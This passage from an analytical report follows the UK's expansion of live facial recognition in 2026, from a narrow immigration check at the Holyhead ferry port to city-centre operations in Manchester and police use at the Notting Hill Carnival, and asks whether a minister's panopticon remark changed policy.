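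The reforms of January 2026 are at very different stages. The government has been paying for more camera vans and opened its police AI centre in June, neither of which needed new legislation. The law meant to govern the cameras does not yet exist. Ministers plan to put the new rules in the Police Reform Bill, which Liberty described in November as still to come.

### From ports to city centres

On the day the Home Office promised stronger safeguards, The Guardian and Liberty's journalists revealed that it also planned to use live facial recognition for immigration enforcement. Harkness (2026), in *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, reports that the cameras would scan for people who had overstayed their visas, were due for removal or had returned after removal. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) mentions transport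 hubs and public events as possible locations.

Immigration Enforcement had used facial recognition in a much smaller scheme. Its *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* limits the cameras to specified ports, where officers can look for people returning in breach of a deportation order or wanted on a warrant for an immigration crime. A trial at Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port, began in November 2025 and led to three arrests in nine days.

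In *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, McConvey (2026) reported in October that the agency had set rules on watchlists, accuracy and cooperation with the police. On 5 November, a day after the newspaper reports, Harkness found that the Home Office had removed relevant documents from its website. The Home Office published a policy on 18 November. The removal may have been routine preparation for the new version, but it was bound to look bad so soon after the reports.

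A week later, immigration officers and Greater Manchester Police ran their first joint operation, with two camera vans in Piccadilly Gardens in central Manchester. Campaigners watched and sometimes intervened. Their account, Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026), is hostile but contains useful detail. They counted 10 to 15 police officers and 8 to 10 immigration officers, and on the first day they saw several police arrests but no immigration arrests.

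According to the official signs, immigration officers were looking for people "attempting to enter the UK" in breach of a deportation order, although the vans were in Manchester city centre, not at a border. The signs stood right beside the vans, and the campaigners estimated that the cameras could recognise faces from at least 50 metres away. If so, people could not read the notice and turn back before the software scanned them. Once, after an alert, officers stopped the wrong person before finding someone else in a similar black puffer jacket. The software may have matched the face correctly, and the officers may then have lost track of the person in the crowd, a mistake that laboratory tests of accuracy would not detect.

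This is the clearest example so far of the function creep that critics predicted in January. In about a year, immigration officers went from checking ferry passengers for a narrow group of people to scanning shoppers in a city centre, before Parliament had passed any law about it. The plans also cast doubt on the unnamed government source's assurance that people who were not criminals would not be watched, since someone who has overstayed a visa may have no conviction.

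The Manchester operation also used the cameras in a way closer to what Mahmood probably had in mind as justice secretary. According to Right to Remain, police stopped people because they were on bail or licence, checked whether they were keeping to their conditions, and found no breaches. Police similarly used facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026 to stop 86 registered sex offenders. They arrested seven for breaching orders or registration requirements and apparently found no grounds to arrest the other 79.

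Used this way, a camera van helps police supervise offenders as well as find fugitives. Someone on licence who knows that police might recognise him in any busy street has a reason to behave even when no officer is around. This applies Bentham's principle to a city, although the vans are in only a few places at a time.

### Whether the remark made a difference

Mahmood's remark does not appear to have changed any policy. The Met had been using the cameras for years, and the Holyhead trial, the plans for a new law and the public consultation had all begun before she spoke to Blair. She was already preparing the white paper too, and it was published eight days after The Telegraph's report, which left too little time for much rewriting.

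The remark reached the Home Office through the consultation. Big Brother Watch quoted it on the first page of its submission and wrote that Mahmood "seems to share" a vision of permanent and universal identity checks. The group presented the words as her current aim and left out that she was talking about her time as justice secretary, so officials received the same shortened version that had spread online. The group based its recommendations on the law, the error rates and the experience of other countries, and would almost certainly have made them without the remark.

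The change of prime minister in July is a more likely cause of at least part of the delay than the remark, and departments often miss their own deadlines. The government might also have delayed its response to avoid talk of a panopticon. Campaigners and the Lords had been asking for stricter rules since well before December 2025, and misidentifications such as Thompson's gave ministers a better reason to offer a stronger watchdog than the publicity around the remark did, though the publicity may have helped persuade them.

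The remark probably affected the critics more than the government. It let them quote a minister's own words and describe what they feared in a way ordinary readers could picture. Their campaign did not stop the facial recognition vans, and Mahmood was still promoting the technology as Home Secretary eleven months later.
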